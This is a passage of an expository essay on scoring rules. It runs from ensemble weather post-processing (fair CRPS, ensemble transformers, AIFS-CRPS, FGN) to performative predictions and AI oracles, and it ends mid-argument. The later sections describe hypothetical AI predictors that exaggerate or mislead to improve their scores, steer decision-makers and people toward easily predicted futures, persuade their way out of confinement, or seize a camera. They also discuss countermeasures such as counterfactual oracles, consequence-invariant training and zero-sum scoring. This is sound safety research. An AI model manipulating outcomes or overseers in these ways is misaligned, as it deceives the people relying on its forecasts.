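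Minimising the unadjusted CRPS instead produces corrected members that vary too little from one occasion to the next. With three members, the best b is again 0.75 but the best c is 0.97, and the corrected members have only 69% of the variance of the outcomes, although the spread-error ratio is exactly 1 at every ensemble size. The variance is too low because the mean is shrunk, which is sensible with only three members because their average is a noisy estimate of s. Roberts considers this a tolerable compromise when s accounts for most of the variation, but finds no good choice between the two scores when s accounts for little, as in forecasts several weeks ahead.

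One can also set b and c without minimising a score. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues require that the ensemble members vary as much as the observations do, and that the spread match the error. Roberts notes that for forecasts that are already reliable, constraints of this kind lead to b = c = 1 if they allow properly for ensemble size.

### Networks whose members exchange information

In practice, post-processing increasingly relies on neural networks, which can learn far more complicated corrections. The transformer, the type of network behind current language models, updates each item in a list by mixing in information from the others, with weights calculated from the items themselves. This operation is called attention. In a language model, the items are pieces of text. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues, at ECMWF and Microsoft, adapted an earlier proposal in which the items are the members of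 an ensemble, so the network corrects each member using information from the rest. Roberts calls this an *ensemble transformer*.

It is attractive because it accepts any number of ensemble members. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues trained theirs on old forecasts with 11 members and applied it to the operational ensemble of 51. It improved the CRPS of temperature forecasts by about 20% and of precipitation forecasts by about 2%. The simpler member-by-member method kept the spread of the temperature forecasts closer to the error in the first few forecast steps.

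For temperature, however, they trained with a score that treats the ensemble as a bell curve, and such a score doesn't reward exaggerating the curve's width. Their success with temperature therefore doesn't show what happens when such a network minimises the adjusted CRPS, which is what Roberts tested.

Roberts took 46-day ECMWF forecasts of the air temperature two metres above the ground and averaged them into six weekly means. To have enough examples, ECMWF had run a recent version of its model from four past dates a month between 1959 and 2023, producing 3,120 forecasts with nine members each. Roberts trained the networks on the years up to 2017 to match ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, and kept 2018–2020 and 2021–2023 for evaluation. He also had 100-member forecasts from the same model for 24 start dates between 2018 and 2023.

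Roberts compared the ensemble transformer with a new design, the *trajectory transformer*. It has the same layers and the same 22 inputs, which include winds, pressure and the height of the land. But its attention runs across the six weeks of a single member's forecast, so week 3 can use information from week 2, but no member can use information from another. He trained each design to minimise the adjusted CRPS, once with all nine members and once with three picked at random for each batch of training examples.

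The trajectory transformer gave nearly identical results with three and nine members. Its penalty was lower than that of the raw forecasts, and its spread closely matched its error. The ensemble transformer trained on nine members had a slightly lower penalty still, but its spread was about 20% larger than its error. Trained on three, it had a much lower penalty, but its spread far exceeded its error. The formula from the idealised case gives a spread-error ratio of 1.27 for nine members and 2.45 for three. The nine-member ratio is close to the network's, although the network can do much more than stretch distances from a mean. This is probably because, as Roberts points out, attention in this network adds to each member a weighted sum of the members' deviations from the ensemble mean.

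With three members, the error of the ensemble mean also rose along with the spread. Both became unstable and reached about ten times their values in the raw forecasts, whereas recalibration had improved the mean in the idealised case. The score's formula may explain this. When the highest of three members already lies above the outcome, raising it by one degree adds a third of a degree to both the average distance from the outcome and the credit for spread. These cancel, so the score stays the same even if that member drifts far away and shifts the mean with it.

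### A gain that disappears with 100 members

Both designs removed systematic errors in average temperature, especially over land, so most of their improvement was real. To check for other improvements, Roberts looked at *anomalies*, the differences between each forecast and the average forecast for that time of year and number of weeks ahead. Removing a constant bias does not change the anomalies, so it does not improve their scores.

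From week 2 to week 6, the ensemble transformer appeared clearly better on nine-member anomalies than both the raw forecasts and the trajectory transformer. On the 100-member forecasts, the same trained network produced anomalies that scored worse than the raw ones. The trajectory transformer scored about the same with nine members as with 100.

The nine-member result came from years that the network had not trained on. Testing a model on new data usually reveals whether it has memorised its training examples, but it did not expose this problem, because the ensemble transformer's members also depended on one another on the new dates and the adjusted CRPS rewarded that dependence there too. The fault lay in the problem the network was given, which let the members depend on one another but scored them with a rule that assumes they are independent.

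Roberts presents the trajectory transformer as proof that a network can be independent of ensemble size, and does not recommend it for operational use. It removed bias but otherwise improved the anomalies little, and in week 1 it made them slightly worse, which he attributes to some overfitting. It must also correct each member without using the mean or spread of its ensemble. His evidence comes from one variable and one forecasting system, and the 100-member comparison uses only 24 start dates.

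Roberts suggests that designers who want to keep the exchange of information between ensemble members train on the unadjusted CRPS with a large ensemble. This is a reasonable compromise only if the dependence between members fades as more are added, as it does in his idealised case. If the dependence persists, even the unadjusted score no longer measures what it should. He also mentions adding a reliability requirement to the training objective, or finding a fair score for the particular form of dependence, though nobody knows whether such a score exists for these networks.

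### An almost fair score

ECMWF also has a model that generates the whole forecast by machine learning. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses its own prediction as the starting point for the next six hours. Each member comes from a separate run of the same network with its own random noise, so the members are independent given the starting state. This makes the adjusted CRPS fair for them, and the designers can therefore train with very few members. They used four for a version with grid points about 110 km apart and two for a version with a 30 km grid.

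They nevertheless found a weakness in the fair score. If every member but one equals the outcome exactly, the remaining member can take any value without changing the score. With two members, this follows from the rule that a pair has no penalty if it brackets the outcome, because a pair with x₁ = y brackets y wherever x₂ lies. The weakness is a special case of the freedom that the highest of Roberts's three members had.

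Exact matches would be rare if computers stored numbers with unlimited precision. To save time and memory, developers commonly train such networks with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and this coarse rounding makes exact matches more likely. Lang and colleagues therefore trained on the *almost fair* CRPS, a mixture of 95% of the fair score and 5% of the unadjusted one. With two members, the mixture reduces the credit for spread by 2.5%. If x₁ hits the outcome and x₂ misses by a distance d, the penalty is now 0.0125d instead of zero, so training always pushes x₂ towards the outcome, though weakly.

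The mixture brings back a little of the bias that the adjustment removed. For a standard normal outcome and two independent members drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, the best standard deviation is 0.95 under the almost fair score, compared with 0.38 under the unadjusted score. With four members, the best standard deviation under the almost fair score is 0.98.

The small unadjusted share would do little to stop members that could coordinate. A predictor that chose both numbers together would do best under the almost fair score by always answering −2.24 and +2.24, with 1.25% of outcomes falling below the lower number and 1.25% above the higher. AIFS-CRPS is protected against this because its members are run separately, while the change to the score deals only with the stray member.

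Lang and colleagues compared 50-member forecasts from AIFS-CRPS with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for February to September 2024. AIFS-CRPS scored 5–20% better for most variables above the surface, though it could score worse in the stratosphere. Outside the tropics, its ensemble was also too wide for several variables, such as the height at which pressure falls to 500 hPa, about half its sea-level value.

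The ensemble's starting states are a more likely cause of its excess spread than dependence between members, although such dependence would have the same effect. In training, all members started from the same state of the atmosphere. In use, they start from the slightly different states that ECMWF prepares for its physics-based ensemble. ECMWF deliberately enlarges some of the differences between these states to give that ensemble enough spread. AIFS-CRPS makes smaller errors and probably doesn't need the extra spread. Lang and colleagues report that first tests with altered starting states improved reliability, although they don't show the results. They also warn that a network trained from a single starting state may learn to represent uncertainty about that state through its noise. Starting its members from different states would then count that uncertainty twice.

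If this diagnosis is right, the fault comes from a difference between training and use, and a new score would not fix it. *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026) describes the same setup in AIFS-ENS, the ECMWF ensemble system that grew out of AIFS-CRPS. Its members all started from the same state in training, but in operation they start from states taken from the physics-based ensemble.

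### Scores for one place at a time

A weather map contains millions of numbers, and these models compute the CRPS for each number separately before averaging. The average therefore doesn't measure whether the relationships between the numbers are right. Suppose two neighbouring towns each have a 50% chance of rain, and storms are so large that it rains in both or in neither. A predictor is right if half its sampled maps show rain in both towns and the other half show rain in neither. A predictor that draws each town's weather separately gets the same expected score, because it has the correct probability for each town. But it gives a 25% chance of rain in both towns when the true chance is 50%, which matters to anyone living downstream of both.

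Realistic and unrealistic maps score equally well here, so a predictor that produces either kind is optimal under the score. Something else must determine which predictor training produces.

In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), Alet, Price and colleagues describe FGN, a model trained at Google DeepMind that produces 87 million numbers for each six-hour step, covering temperature, wind, humidity and other variables at many heights. They trained it by scoring two samples at a time with the fair CRPS, averaged over all places and variables. They acknowledge that this score can't guarantee realistic maps, because a separate model for each location could minimise it while ignoring every correlation between places.

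FGN's maps turned out to be realistic in most of the ways they tested. They compared it with GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model that learned explicitly to reproduce whole maps, on forecasts for 2023. FGN's CRPS at single locations was 6.5% better on average. To test the correlations, Alet and colleagues scored quantities that combine many numbers:

- For averages over regions between 120 km and 3,828 km across, FGN's CRPS was 8.7% better, and for the highest value within each region it was 7.5% better.
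- For wind speed, which depends on the eastward and northward winds together, it was 4.8% better.
- For the difference between two pressure surfaces, an important quantity in forecasting tropical cyclones, it was 7.8% better.

These comparisons are indirect, since better forecasts at each location would also improve the regional averages somewhat. A more direct test breaks each map into waves of different lengths and compares their strength with that in the real atmosphere. FGN's forecasts matched the real strengths well for most variables and did not blur small details as the forecast went on. Some fields had too much variation at wavelengths around 100 km, and a few humidity maps showed a honeycomb pattern that followed the network's internal grid.

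Alet and colleagues credit FGN's success mainly to how randomness enters the network. For each member and each step, they draw 32 random numbers, and the same 32 influence the calculation at every point on the globe. AIFS-CRPS draws separate noise for each point of its internal grid. Because the whole map shares so few random numbers, FGN can't vary its forecast for one town independently of its forecast for the next. Alet and colleagues speculate that the easiest way for FGN to get every location right is therefore to learn how the locations vary together.

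The full version of FGN may produce realistic maps for another reason. In its last stage of training, it forecast up to eight steps in a row, each starting from the previous one, so an unrealistic map could worsen later scores. To rule this out, Alet and colleagues trained a smaller version on single steps only, with the same capacity as GenCast. It beat GenCast on more than 90% of the single-location comparisons and generally on the combined quantities. Realistic maps therefore don't require multi-step training, though this experiment doesn't isolate the role of the 32 numbers. The honeycomb pattern may be a sign that 32 is slightly too few, and Alet and colleagues suggest trying more.

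They also had to account for dependence between members when evaluating FGN. Its 56-member ensemble combines four separately trained networks, each of which supplies exactly 14 members. Fixing these numbers spreads the members more evenly than picking a network at random for each member would, so the fair score's assumption of independent members fails. They therefore reported the unadjusted CRPS.

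Other groups have changed the score instead of relying on the network's structure. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) presents a regional model trained by breaking its maps into waves and applying the almost fair CRPS to each wave's strength and position, as well as to each grid point. Because a wave runs across the whole region, the model can get it right only if its values at different places fit together. The score still treats each wave separately, so it rewards only some of the correlations between places.

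*Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) warns that models trained on scores for single places tend to show too little fine detail, a less favourable view of these scores than FGN's results might encourage. It adds a wave-based term. With this term, its model trained stably on two samples with a large supply of random numbers, without needing FGN's short list of noise or a mixture of fair and unadjusted scores.

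## A forecast that changes what it forecasts

A newspaper that publishes the chance of a bank run can change that chance, because readers who see a high number may withdraw their money. A forecast that changes the probability of its own outcome in this way is called a *performative prediction*. The term is recent, but Perdomo (2025) notes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that Morgenstern, Merton, Simon and others debated through the twentieth century how well social events can be predicted when the predictions affect what people do.

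Once a forecast p is public, the event has probability f(p). Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows f but the person who sets the scoring rule does not. A forecast is a *fixed point* if f(p) = p, meaning that it is accurate after accounting for its own effect. They use fixed points as their standard of honesty because a reader can still rely on such a forecast after reading it.

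If f is continuous, it has at least one fixed point, because its graph starts at or above 0 and ends at or below 1 and so must meet the diagonal. If f jumps, it may have no fixed point. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine policymakers who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above one half. The outbreak happens exactly when there is no distancing. Any forecast above one half therefore makes the true chance 0, and any other forecast makes it 1, so no forecast is accurate.

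### A linear example

Suppose a forecaster publishes the chance that a fundraising campaign will reach its target. Donors prefer campaigns that look likely to succeed, so the chance of success is

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

The campaign succeeds 30% of the time if she announces 0 and 80% of the time if she announces 1. The only fixed point is p = 0.6.

She pays the squared error, so her expected penalty is

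f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = p² + f(p)(1 − 2p).

Substituting 0.3 + 0.5p for f(p) makes the squared terms cancel and leaves an expected penalty of 0.3 − 0.1p. The accurate forecast of 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.24. The penalty falls as p rises, so she does best by announcing that success is certain. Her expected penalty is then 0.20, although the true chance of success is 0.8.

A rain forecaster could change only the inaccuracy, (p − q)², and not the uncertainty, q(1 − q). Here, announcing 1 adds 0.04 for inaccuracy but lowers the uncertainty from 0.24 to 0.16. Even a slight exaggeration improves the score. Announcing 0.61 makes the true chance 0.605, which adds only 0.000025 for inaccuracy and lowers the uncertainty by about 0.001.

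The size of the exaggeration depends on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. The table keeps the fixed point at 0.6 and varies the slope α in f(p) = 0.6 + α(p − 0.6). An honest forecaster would have an expected penalty of 0.240 in every row.

| Slope α | Best report | Chance that results | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.239 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.232 |
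| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.200 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.080 |

The gap between the report and the resulting chance shrinks again when the influence is very strong, because almost any forecast then comes close to fulfilling itself. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, solved this linear case and found that a forecaster exaggerates upwards if the fixed point is above one half and downwards if it is below.

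### Why proper scores reward extreme outcomes

Every strictly proper rule creates this incentive, not just the squared error. Each has a convex reward curve G, and an honest forecaster's expected reward is the height of G at q. If she can influence q, she has a reason to move it to where the curve is higher, and a convex curve is highest at one of its ends. For the squared error and the logarithmic score, both ends are equally high, so she gains from pushing q towards 0 or 1, whichever is easier.

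A short calculation shows how this conflicts with accuracy. Let g(p) be the slope of the curve at p. Her expected reward is still read off the tangent at p, but now at the point f(p):

G(p) + g(p)(f(p) − p).

The derivative of the expected score is g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p), where g(p) is the slope of the curve. At a fixed point the first term is zero, which leaves g(p)f′(p). A fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 can therefore be a best response only if the curve is flat there or a small change in the forecast has no effect on the outcome. The curve for the squared error is flat only at one half. Other rules can have a flat point elsewhere, but a strictly convex curve has at most one.

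Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, and every probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is an f whose only fixed point is that probability but for which some other report scores better. This f can even have a slope below 1, so that a change in the forecast produces a smaller change in the actual probability. They also show that under fairly mild conditions, if a smooth f is drawn at random, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1.

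Their example of a bank run shows what can go wrong. The chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate. Under the squared error, the forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected penalty, 0.09, although almost everyone would prefer the first. Neither is the best response. Announcing a certain run has an expected penalty of only 0.054, and makes a run 94.6% likely.

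*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a medical example. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A predictor that minimises expected squared error will report exactly 70%, which is just low enough that the patient doesn't get the extra care. Its expected squared error is then 0.13. Any higher report would have an expected squared error of at least 0.41, because the patient would get the extra care and the risk would fall to 20%, far below the prediction.

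### How large the error can be

Setting the derivative above to zero also gives the size of the error. At a best response strictly between 0 and 1,

|p − f(p)| = |f′(p)| × |g(p)| / g′(p).

The error is the forecast's influence multiplied by the ratio of the curve's slope to its curvature. Under squared-error scoring, that ratio is the distance of p from one half. In the table row with α = 0.4, the best report is 0.3 above one half, so the error is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

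Oesterheld and colleagues derive a bound of this form for any number of outcomes. For a yes-or-no forecast under the squared error, it implies that if the slope of f never exceeds L, the error is at most L/2. For example, if the true chance moves by one percentage point for every ten the forecaster moves her report, her report is at most five points off. If L is below 1, her report is also within L/(2(1 − L)) of the fixed point. They calculate that some linear functions reach these limits for slopes up to 0.5.

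They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with 1,000 random linear functions, and solved 948 of them within their time limit. The distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10, and was above 0.138 in a quarter of cases. These distances are well below the bound, but large enough to mislead someone making a decision. Because the functions were random, the average can't be used to estimate how large the errors would be for real banks or elections.

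### Changing the score

For yes-or-no forecasts, a designer can choose a curve whose slope is small relative to its curvature. For the exponential curve G(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio of slope to curvature is 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most L/K. With K = 50, the fundraising forecaster scores best by announcing 0.62, which makes the true chance 0.61.

The drawback is that the stakes become very uneven, because the curvature also determines how much a small misreport lowers the expected score. With K = 50, the same misreport loses about 4,000 times as much when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a model trained this way might predict far worse near one half, and that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars in one case and a few cents in the other. They prove that any rule with errors this small has stakes that vary exponentially.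 The forecaster also still prefers some fixed points to others. The exponential curve always rises, so in the bank example she would announce something close to 0.9.

This repair does not work with three or more outcomes. When the influence is weak, the smallest error any proper rule can guarantee is still at least proportional to the influence. The reason is roughly geometric. A forecast of three outcomes is a point in a triangle, and the curve becomes a bowl-shaped surface above the triangle. To keep errors small, the surface would have to curve strongly relative to its slope in every direction, including sideways along its contour lines. The contour lines would then bend so sharply that they closed into tiny loops around the lowest point. The whole surface cannot do this, because a bowl has only one lowest point and contour lines far from it have to be long. Yes-or-no forecasts avoid the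 problem because they have no sideways direction.

Boeken and colleagues instead remove the part of the penalty that makes manipulation worthwhile. They estimate the uncertainty q(1 − q) from repeated outcomes and subtract it. Suppose the forecaster publishes the same p for two similar campaigns, whose results are independent once the forecast is out. Her penalty is

- (1 − p)² if both succeed,
- p² if both fail,
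- p² − p if only one succeeds.

The expected penalty equals (p − f(p))². For f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p this is 0.25(p − 0.6)², which is lowest at the fixed point, p = 0.6. Subtracting p when the outcomes differ resembles the correction that fair scores make when two ensemble members disagree, and it also relies on independence. The method works for any number of outcomes, but it needs at least two results for each forecast, which a one-off event such as a presidential election can't provide. If there are several fixed points, each has an expected penalty of zero, so the forecaster has no reason under this score to prefer one over another.

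Chan suggests paying the forecaster a flat fee and fining her if an audit catches a misreport. The flat fee gives her no reason to manipulate anyone, and she can avoid the fine by being honest. However, an auditor would have to know roughly what the true probability was, and Chan doesn't know how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. Chan also defines an honest forecast as the probability before publication, so the forecast may be inaccurate once it is published. In one of his models, extreme forecasts move the probability back towards one half, as when supporters of a clear favourite stay at home on election day. Publishing an honest forecast of 0.8 in that model lowers the probability to 0.69.

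### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Another approach is to score a forecast only when it can't have affected anything. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes this for an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions. As a worst case, the paper assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it seeks reward, and that some answer would persuade people to release it.

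Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a *counterfactual oracle*, which gives its answer before a random draw determines whether anyone reads it. Usually the oracle shuts down with no reward, and people then read the answer. Occasionally there is an *erasure*, in which nobody reads the answer and an automatic system scores it with a proper scoring rule once the outcome is known. The oracle has no advance information about whether an erasure will occur, and it can be rewarded only if one does. Its best response is therefore to give the probability of the forecast event if nobody reads the answer, which its answer cannot change.

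The drawback is that the forecast describes what would happen if nobody read it, but people do read it. If the campaign would succeed half the time without a published forecast, the oracle outputs 0.5, and publishing this raises the chance to 0.55.

Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this gap with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the prediction, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people did read it, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for read ones. For a company that would otherwise have earned 6, the trained network predicts 6, and the company earns 7.8 if people read the prediction. A prediction of 10.5 would have been accurate.

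The design also has practical drawbacks. The oracle learns only from erasures, so if one question in a hundred leads to an erasure, it takes about a hundred questions to produce one training example. The automatic system must be able to measure the outcome and resist manipulation. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, someone must test the treatment during an erasure without having seen the answer. People also cannot respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might predict this, and its answer would then describe a world influenced by the second oracle.

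Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects to such questions in principle. Anyone who has read the answer knows that the assumption behind it is false, so if their beliefs affect the outcome, the answer describes a situation they are not in. How much this matters depends on the question. A hospital deciding who needs extra care wants to know a patient's risk without it, so the counterfactual answer of 90% is the right one. But a hospital planning next month's staffing needs to know how many patients will actually die or recover, and the counterfactual answer could be badly wrong.

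### Training that ignores the forecast's effect

A designer can also let people read every forecast but train the predictor as though the forecasts did not affect the outcomes. At each step, training treats the current probability q = f(p) as a constant and adjusts p to improve the score against q. Programmers call the instruction for this a *stop-gradient*, because it makes the derivative leave out the effect of p on q. For the squared error, the remaining derivative is 2(p − f(p)), which is zero only at a fixed point.

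Retraining on fresh outcomes has a similar effect. If the fundraising forecaster starts at 0.9, the campaigns succeed 75% of the time. She then forecasts 0.75, and they succeed 67.5% of the time. Her next forecasts are 0.675 and about 0.64. Each round halves the distance to 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that several procedures of this kind lead to fixed points under suitable conditions. They also find that prediction market prices come close to fixed points if no single trader has much weight.

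These procedures don't always settle. In the intensive care unit, a predicted risk of 90% triggers the extra care, and 20% of patients then die. The predictor lowers its estimate, the unit withdraws the care, and the risk goes back to 90%. Hudson notes that the predictions would keep crossing the 70% threshold.

When training does settle, the fixed point it reaches can depend on where it started. In the bank example, a predictor that starts at 0.55 drifts down to 0.1, and one that starts at 0.65 climbs to 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than selecting a fixed point by its score, because the predictor isn't choosing one to serve a goal. But nobody else is choosing a good one either, and the difference matters greatly to the bank's customers. Perdomo reaches a similar conclusion more generally. He proves that one can always efficiently find accurate forecasts of social events,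 however they influence the data, but shows that these forecasts are often undesirable.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a purely predictive "Scientist AI", acknowledges that even such a system may in effect be free to choose among self-fulfilling prophecies. Heitzig suggests removing this choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities, determined by a rule that the designers set in advance. For simple questions, and under a mild assumption about how people react to intervals, the set runs from the probability of the event when people are given no forecast to the fixed point that repeated questioning would reach. If the campaign would succeed half the time without a forecast, repeated questioning gives 0.55, 0.575 and so on towards 0.6, so the oracle would report the interval from 0.5 to 0.6.

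This rule leaves the oracle nothing to decide, but the interval can be wide and may not contain every self-fulfilling forecast. The oracle also has to estimate how people would react to each possible answer. Heitzig cites earlier work showing that it is difficult to elicit sets of probabilities with proper scoring rules, so designers can't simply train the oracle to give the right interval.

Leaving the forecast's effect out of training also doesn't guarantee that the trained system will ignore it. Most predictors already learn from historical data, which their forecasts could not have affected, but Hudson lists several ways manipulation could still arise. A model might learn to search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers or customers might keep the models that perform best in use, and so unintentionally select for manipulation. Or a model trained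 only on historical data might generalise badly once it can influence outcomes.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to prevent such selection with what they call *consequence-invariant* training. The training objective and every update may depend only on a fixed dataset and the predictor's prior (its starting assumptions about the world). The effects of deployed forecasts never feed back into training, and developers may not use them to choose between candidate models. The predictor can still forecast the consequences of its own answers, but training never rewards it for bringing them about.

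The paper argues that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns are rare among possible predictors, and training doesn't directly favour them because the consequences of predictions don't influence it. From this, the paper derives a mathematical bound on the probability of obtaining a dangerous predictor, which depends on assumptions about how rare these patterns are and how training proceeds. The argument covers hidden goals in the predictor, but not honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. It also relies on labelling source texts as claims or facts, and the paper specifies what this step must achieve without giving an algorithm for it.

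### Forecasters who compete

The remaining approach starts from *conditional forecasts*, which state what will happen under each action people might take. In the Covid-19 example, the forecaster can say that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Both statements stay true whatever policymakers decide. Boeken and colleagues prove that accurate conditional forecasts always exist if the forecast influences the outcome only through the action. No weaker condition guarantees this when we know only which variables affect which.

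Even when an accurate forecast exists, it may not get the best score. Hudson and Boeken et al. both use an example by Othman and Sandholm, in which action A succeeds half the time and action B a quarter of the time. A decision-maker picks whichever has the higher forecast, then scores the forecast for that action only. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker picks A, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster says that A succeeds 20% of the time and is honest about B, the decision-maker picks B, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected error falls to 0.1875. Nobody tests the false claim about A, because A is not chosen. Similarly, a predictor in the intensive care unit can claim that extra care does more harm than good, then score well by confidently forecasting deaths among patients who don't receive it.

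Hudson's solution is to ask at least two forecasters and subtract the others' average score from each one's score. If an ordinary proper scoring rule gives two forecasters rewards s₁ and s₂, the first gets s₁ − s₂ and the second s₂ − s₁. When the decision-maker moves to a more predictable action, both rewards rise, so neither forecaster gains from the move. Whatever action the decision-maker takes, each forecaster still does best by being accurate, because she can't change her rival's reward for that action.

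The decision-maker also needs a way to combine conflicting forecasts, and in one version she uses the more favourable forecast for each action. Suppose both forecasters know the true chances, and the first says 20% for action A while the second honestly says 50%. The decision-maker still chooses A. The first forecaster's expected squared error is then 0.34 against her rival's 0.25, so she loses 0.09. If the first forecaster instead claims that action B succeeds 60% of the time, the decision-maker chooses B and the forecaster loses 0.1225. The forecasters also can't both safely say 20% for A, because either could gain 0.09 by switching to the truth.

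Hudson proves that honesty is an equilibrium, so no forecaster can gain by changing only their own report, and that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action she would prefer if she knew the truth. He also proves that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve this. Such incentives for honesty are therefore unlikely to arise by accident. The decision-maker doesn't have to tell the forecasters which outcomes she wants, whereas paying them a share of her own payoff also works but requires her to write her values down as numbers.

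The theorems assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, that the decision-maker commits to a rule, and that the list of actions is detailed enough to capture the forecast's influence. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks only which restaurant to choose, not which dish. A forecaster could predict that she won't enjoy her lunch, and so push her towards a cheap dish. The method suits a hospital or a company better than a bank run, in which thousands of readers each decide what to do. It gives forecasters only a weak incentive to be honest about actions the decision-maker won't take, although she can strengthen it by choosing at random among the actions she finds acceptable.

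Hudson tested the idea in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities. He deliberately let training exploit the predictions' effect on the decision-maker's choice. Models trained with an ordinary score became the most accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early rise, and her payoff stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and payoff kept rising.

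Hudson also tried to retrain models that had already learned to manipulate. Scoring a model against an exact copy of itself worked about as well as a stop-gradient, since the two produce nearly identical updates. Manipulation fell faster and further when he randomly switched off parts of the network to get two slightly different predictions from the same model, then scored them against each other. Because these predictions could disagree, the result is also some evidence that the method still works when forecasters don't all know the truth. Hudson says the main work left is to find a proof for that case and to test the method on real data.

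## A predictor whose answers shape its later questions

A forecast can change what the predictor is asked next without affecting the outcome it predicts. Suppose a woman is organising ten outdoor concerts, and each morning she asks a predictor for the chance of rain in the town where she is staying. She starts in the hills, where it rains on half of all days. If the first morning's forecast is 0.8 or higher, she moves to the coast, where it rains one day in ten, for the other nine concerts. Otherwise she stays in the hills.

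The penalty is the squared error, and the predictor has all these figures. An honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.25 in the hills and 0.09 at the coast. Announcing 0.8 on the first morning adds (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09 to that day's expected penalty, but makes the other nine days easy to predict.

| First forecast | Penalty on day 1 | Penalty on each later day | Ten-day total |
|---|---|---|---|
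| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 1.15 |

The best answer depends on which problem the designers state. In the *per-input problem*, the predictor takes each question as given and minimises the expected penalty on that question alone, so it should answer 0.5. In the *whole-deployment problem*, it minimises the total over all ten days, so it should answer 0.8. Even with only two concerts, exaggerating would lower the total penalty, because it adds 0.09 on the first day and a single day at the coast saves 0.16. If tomorrow's penalty counts only γ times as much as today's, exaggerating before a two-concert stay lowers the total when 0.16γ is more than 0.09, or when γ is above about 0.56. With γ = 0, this becomes the per-input problem.

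When a predictor's answers do not affect later questions, maximising its total score and maximising its score on each question separately lead to the same best answers, because each answer changes only one term of the total. Designers can therefore specify the total when they mean the score on each question, and notice no difference until people start acting on the answers. Researchers call a predictor *myopic* if it chooses each answer only for that answer's own score.

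### Training on a world the predictor has changed

*Predictors as Agents* describes a hypothetical predictor that assigns probabilities to what a camera in an AI laboratory will record. Training reduces the mismatch between its forecasts and the actual recording. The researchers consult it before they hire people or choose projects, so its forecasts influence later recordings. According to the essay, a powerful predictor would learn about this influence, find several forecasts that would each come true if announced, and output the one that scores best.

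In one of its examples, Bob suspects his colleague Alice of plotting against him. If the predictor forecasts that Alice will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it forecasts that she will support him, he makes peace with her, and she supports him. The predictor would pick whichever future is easier to predict. With enough possible futures to choose from, it could pick an extreme one, such as a future in which a speech makes everyone who hears it repeat it.

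The author later concluded that this argument was wrong and added the reason at the top. Suppose the predictor gives future A a probability of 70% and future B 30%, and each comes about that often because people act on the forecasts. The split then already matches the recordings, so training has nothing to correct. If the average penalty is 0.25 on recordings of A and 0.09 on recordings of B, switching entirely to B would cut the overall average from 0.202 to 0.09. But training improves the forecasts of A on recordings of A and the forecasts of B on recordings of B, without ever comparing those two overall averages. The author now expects such a predictor to favour whichever self-fulfilling forecasts are simplest to learn, which might still look strange but would not be a search for the most predictable future.

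### A predictor trained on fixed data

Langosco argues in *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* that a predictor could become dangerous even if its answers never affect its training data. He uses "consequentialist" to mean a system that considers a wide range of actions and rules out no route to its objective. If such a system aimed to predict a camera's output accurately, its best plan would be to seize the camera and feed it a blank picture for ever.

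The obvious defence is to train the predictor on past data by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps that lower the penalty. No one acts on the predictor's outputs until training is over, so manipulating people never improves its score, and one might expect it not to learn to do so.

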